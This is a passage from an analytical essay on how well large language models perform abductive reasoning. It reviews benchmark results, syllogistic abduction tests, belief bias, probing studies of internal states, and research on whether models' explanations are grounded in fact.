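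Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence against simple memorisation, because models that had memorised the answers should get nearly everything right. That is reasonable, but when people do no better than a coin toss, the official answer may be the problem. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) points out that ART's writers relied on unstated premises, which differ from person to person. At some fairs, for example, jumping up in front of everyone might well be what someone would want to cover up. An item can therefore measure whether a model shares the writer's assumptions as much as whether it reasons well from them.

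### Choosing an explanation and thinking of one

The survey defines abduction as a two-stage process of generating hypotheses and selecting the best of them. The definition follows Lipton and covers both Peirce's sense of the word and the modern one. It also helps interpret earlier results, because some researchers had tested only selection and others only generation, and both groups called it abduction.

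The paper tests 11 models on both kinds of task. These are the selection results for the two OpenAI models, with human averages where earlier studies reported them.

| Test | What the model chooses | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | What happened between two observations | 87.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | The better answer to a question of cause and effect | 87.4% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
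| DDXPlus | The patient's most likely disease | 75.2% | 79.8% | – |
| True Detective | The solution to a long mystery | 39.7% | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR | The murderer in a long story | 68.0% | 60.8% | 92.1% |

Short items were much easier than long stories with scattered clues. But the True Detective scores were soon out of date. In AbductionBench, Gemini-3.8-Flash reached about 73 per cent on a sample of 50 mysteries, well above the human average, though the best human solvers score above 80.

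The benefit of a list of candidates is clearest in the medical test. GPT-5.4 had the right diagnosis among its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked diagnoses from a list, but only 63 per cent of the time when it had to think of three itself. The list removes the danger of a bad lot, because the test's designers made sure it included the true disease. Nobody can guarantee that for a real patient, so the lower score is a better guide to how the model would do with one.

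Generated explanations are harder to mark, because several may be good. On AbductionRules, where a model supplies a missing fact that usually has one short form, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent. On ProofWriter, where different facts could fill the gap, it scored 21.5 per cent, partly because only a particular answer was marked correct. The ranking of models also depended on the measure. GPT-4o's explanations for ART were the closest in wording to those people had written, but in direct comparisons with the human explanations, GPT-5.4's won 71 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's 68 per cent. Some of the survey's scores came from a language model acting as judge, so a win may partly reflect what another model rates highly.

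The survey also compared abduction with the other two kinds of inference, using results from three earlier studies. The median accuracy was 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. Most combinations of model and method that did well on deduction scored below 50 per cent on abduction, so being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other. But the medians are weak evidence of which is harder in general, because each kind of inference had its own test sets. Someone could reverse the order by choosing easier abductive problems, such as those in ART.

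Salimi and colleagues also tested how models handle evidence that arrives gradually, which ART and most other tests don't do. In one task, a model had to work out which group was behind a series of cyberattacks. It received 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and named a group after each turn. Models rarely changed their first answer. This is a fault only when that answer is wrong, but new evidence should sometimes lead a model to change its answer. The researchers had turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning for this task, so the result doesn't show how models behave when they can think each turn through.

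On the tasks that gave all the evidence at the start, longer chains of reasoning went with lower accuracy. Arthur's results suggest that models write more about difficult items, which they would get wrong more often anyway, so this correlation is not good evidence that longer reasoning makes models less accurate.

### Peirce's beans again

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) draws on Peirce's early idea that abduction rearranges the parts of a syllogism. A model received a rule and an observation, such as "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white", and chose between a hypothesis (the balls were in the bag), its denial and "Neither is a good explanation". Abe and colleagues wrote 216 of these problems and 216 matching deduction problems.

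"Neither" was the right answer to half of the abductive problems. To get these right, a model has to distinguish a conclusion that is merely true from one that explains the observation. For example, if all white things were in the bag, then the white balls were in the bag, but being there doesn't explain why they are white.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples |
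|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 29% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38% | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37% | 75% | 53% | 85% |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 got none of the "neither" problems right, so its overall score could not exceed 50 per cent. Llama-3-70B got 63 per cent of them right after seeing eight examples. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room to reason first, so their scores are not evidence of what models of late 2026 can do. Peirce himself came to find the syllogistic form unhelpful, and a model that does badly on this puzzle could still be good at explaining frustrated shoppers.

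Abe and colleagues also looked for *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Some of their rules contradict common sense, such as "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy". Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47 per cent of the abductive problems whose rules fit common sense and 35 per cent of those whose rules contradict it. The difference is only eight problems out of 66, but all four models did worse when the rules contradicted common sense, with and without examples. With examples, Llama-3-70B's gap shrank to one problem.

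Belief bias is clearly an error in deduction, where the task is to accept the premises and see what follows. It is less clearly an error in abduction, where reasoners are supposed to use their world model. Someone who doubts that a sweet restaurant makes only spicy food has good reason to doubt an explanation that depends on that claim. The models were still wrong by the rules of this test, which specified what to assume, but this habit may be useful elsewhere.

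### Text statistics or a world model?

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason abductively. People have written down many explanations that they reached by abduction, and a model that learns to continue such text will produce text of the same form. If asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then choose the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer, but on this view the model is only reproducing the usual pattern of such answers.

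Floridi and colleagues mostly cite failures as evidence. Models that solve a puzzle in a familiar form sometimes fail on a slightly changed version, which suggests that they learned the puzzle's form. They also invent sources and give explanations when they should report that they have none. Most importantly, a model on its own can't test an explanation against the world, for example by checking a battery. Floridi and colleagues would therefore treat its explanations like "the opinion of an anonymous forum poster".

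Floridi and colleagues answer the objection that models sometimes outperform people by saying that the models have seen so many similar problems. This is hard to refute, since almost any problem resembles something in an enormous collection of text, but for the same reason it is a weak explanation unless somebody can say in advance which problems are too unfamiliar. Their claim that successive GPT models added nothing extraordinary beyond scale and more data also leaves out an important change in training. Developers now reward models for correct answers as well as for predicting human text. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) applies this to abduction, with rewards for reaching the right explanation, covering the evidence and reasoning from the evidence to the explanation. Such a model still produces one token at a time, as Floridi and colleagues say of reasoning models, but its output is no longer just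 the most typical human continuation.

The other side looks inside the models. If a model only tracked which words usually occur together, there would be no reason to expect its internal states to separate possible events from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues tested this with sentences of four kinds. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense. They worked as follows:

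1. They gave a model two sentences that differed in kind but were otherwise nearly the same, and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the final full stop.
2. They subtracted one list from the other.
3. They averaged the differences over many pairs, which gave a direction pointing, for example, from impossible towards probable.
4. They took new pairs of sentences from other studies and checked which sentence's internal state lay further along that direction.

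In models with at least two billion weights, this method sorted new pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. It also worked on pairs designed to mislead a program that relies only on individual words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

The directions also matched people's uncertainty. For each event, the table shows the share of people who judged it possible and two estimates of the probability that it is possible, one from the internal states of Google's Gemma-2-9B and one from the model's sentence probabilities.

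| Event | People | From internal states | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Five hours without sleep | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Five days without sleep | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Five years without sleep | 5% | 25% | 60% |

"Five hours without sleep" and "five years without sleep" are worded almost identically, but a model's internal states distinguish them. This is strong evidence that a model has information beyond how common a phrase is. It also suggests why asking a model for a judgement can work better than scoring a sentence by its probability, since the answer can draw on information that the probability doesn't reflect.

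A single scale of probability may be too coarse to capture people's judgements as well. *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, which supplied many of the sentences, found that people give impossible and inconceivable events almost the same likelihood rating, close to zero, yet can easily tell them apart. Lepori and colleagues found that models learn to pick out inconceivable events first and learn the finest distinction, between improbable and impossible events, last.

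None of this shows that a model uses these directions when it ranks explanations. Lepori and colleagues changed what some models wrote by pushing their internal states along a direction, but they call this evidence preliminary. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and the sentences described single events without any evidence to explain. Knowing that a housemate's snack and a burglar's are both possible isn't enough to tell which better explains the crumbs on the table. Ranking them also requires a sense of how common each is and what traces each would leave.

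Floridi and colleagues could reply that the directions are themselves statistics learned from text. That is true, but if those statistics separate what can happen from what can't, they already do some of what a world model does, even though they come from text. The sceptical case is stronger on checking facts, since a model can represent that clouds are impossible to clean and still be unable to find out whether a particular battery is flat.

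### Attractive explanations and true ones

Models may also favour explanations people like over ones that are true. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) uses Lipton's terms to argue that training on text people find compelling rewards loveliness rather than likeliness. He tested whether models' explanations hold up in two technical tasks whose results don't depend on anyone's taste.

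In the first, a model repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions that tell a compiler how to turn a program into fast machine code, and explained why each change should help. The changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but the measurements supported only 41 per cent of the explanations. In one case, the model proposed a change to reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fastest memory. The program ran about 1 per cent faster, but the rate of such failures stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so the change had worked for some other reason.

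In the second task, a model adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Here the pattern reversed, with 90 per cent of the explanations correct but only 60 per cent of the changes helping. Once, the model correctly worked out why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error by 52 per cent.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from the measurements available to the model. A processor's measurements reveal little about what happens inside it, so the model relies on familiar explanations from its training. Training a network produces direct measurements of what is going wrong. That seems plausible, but the tasks also differed in the number of possible changes and in how much reliable advice people have written about each. He accepts that the study can't separate these causes.

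The results show that a confident, well-constructed explanation can be wrong even when the advice attached to it works. The study never measured how attractive the explanations were, so the results don't establish the broader claim about loveliness, that models choose attractive explanations over true ones. An explanation also counted as right if the predicted measurement changed, which could happen by coincidence. The 90 per cent in the second task is hard to reconcile with a general preference for attractive falsehoods. A direct test would offer a model two explanations, one more attractive and the other better supported, and record which it chose.

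Galitsky (2026), in *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, describes a case that such a test could use. Someone has an attack of gout after walking in cold water. A model may explain that the cold made uric acid form crystals, which set off the attack. This explanation is short and easy to follow, but according to Galitsky cold alone doesn't trigger gout, which depends on several interacting conditions in the body. Galitsky proposes a program that searches for rival explanations and rejects the original if a rival's assumptions carry a lower penalty. The program bases the penalty partly on how often the relevant words appear on the web. This has the same weakness as scoring by wording, because a popular misconception about gout is also common on the web.
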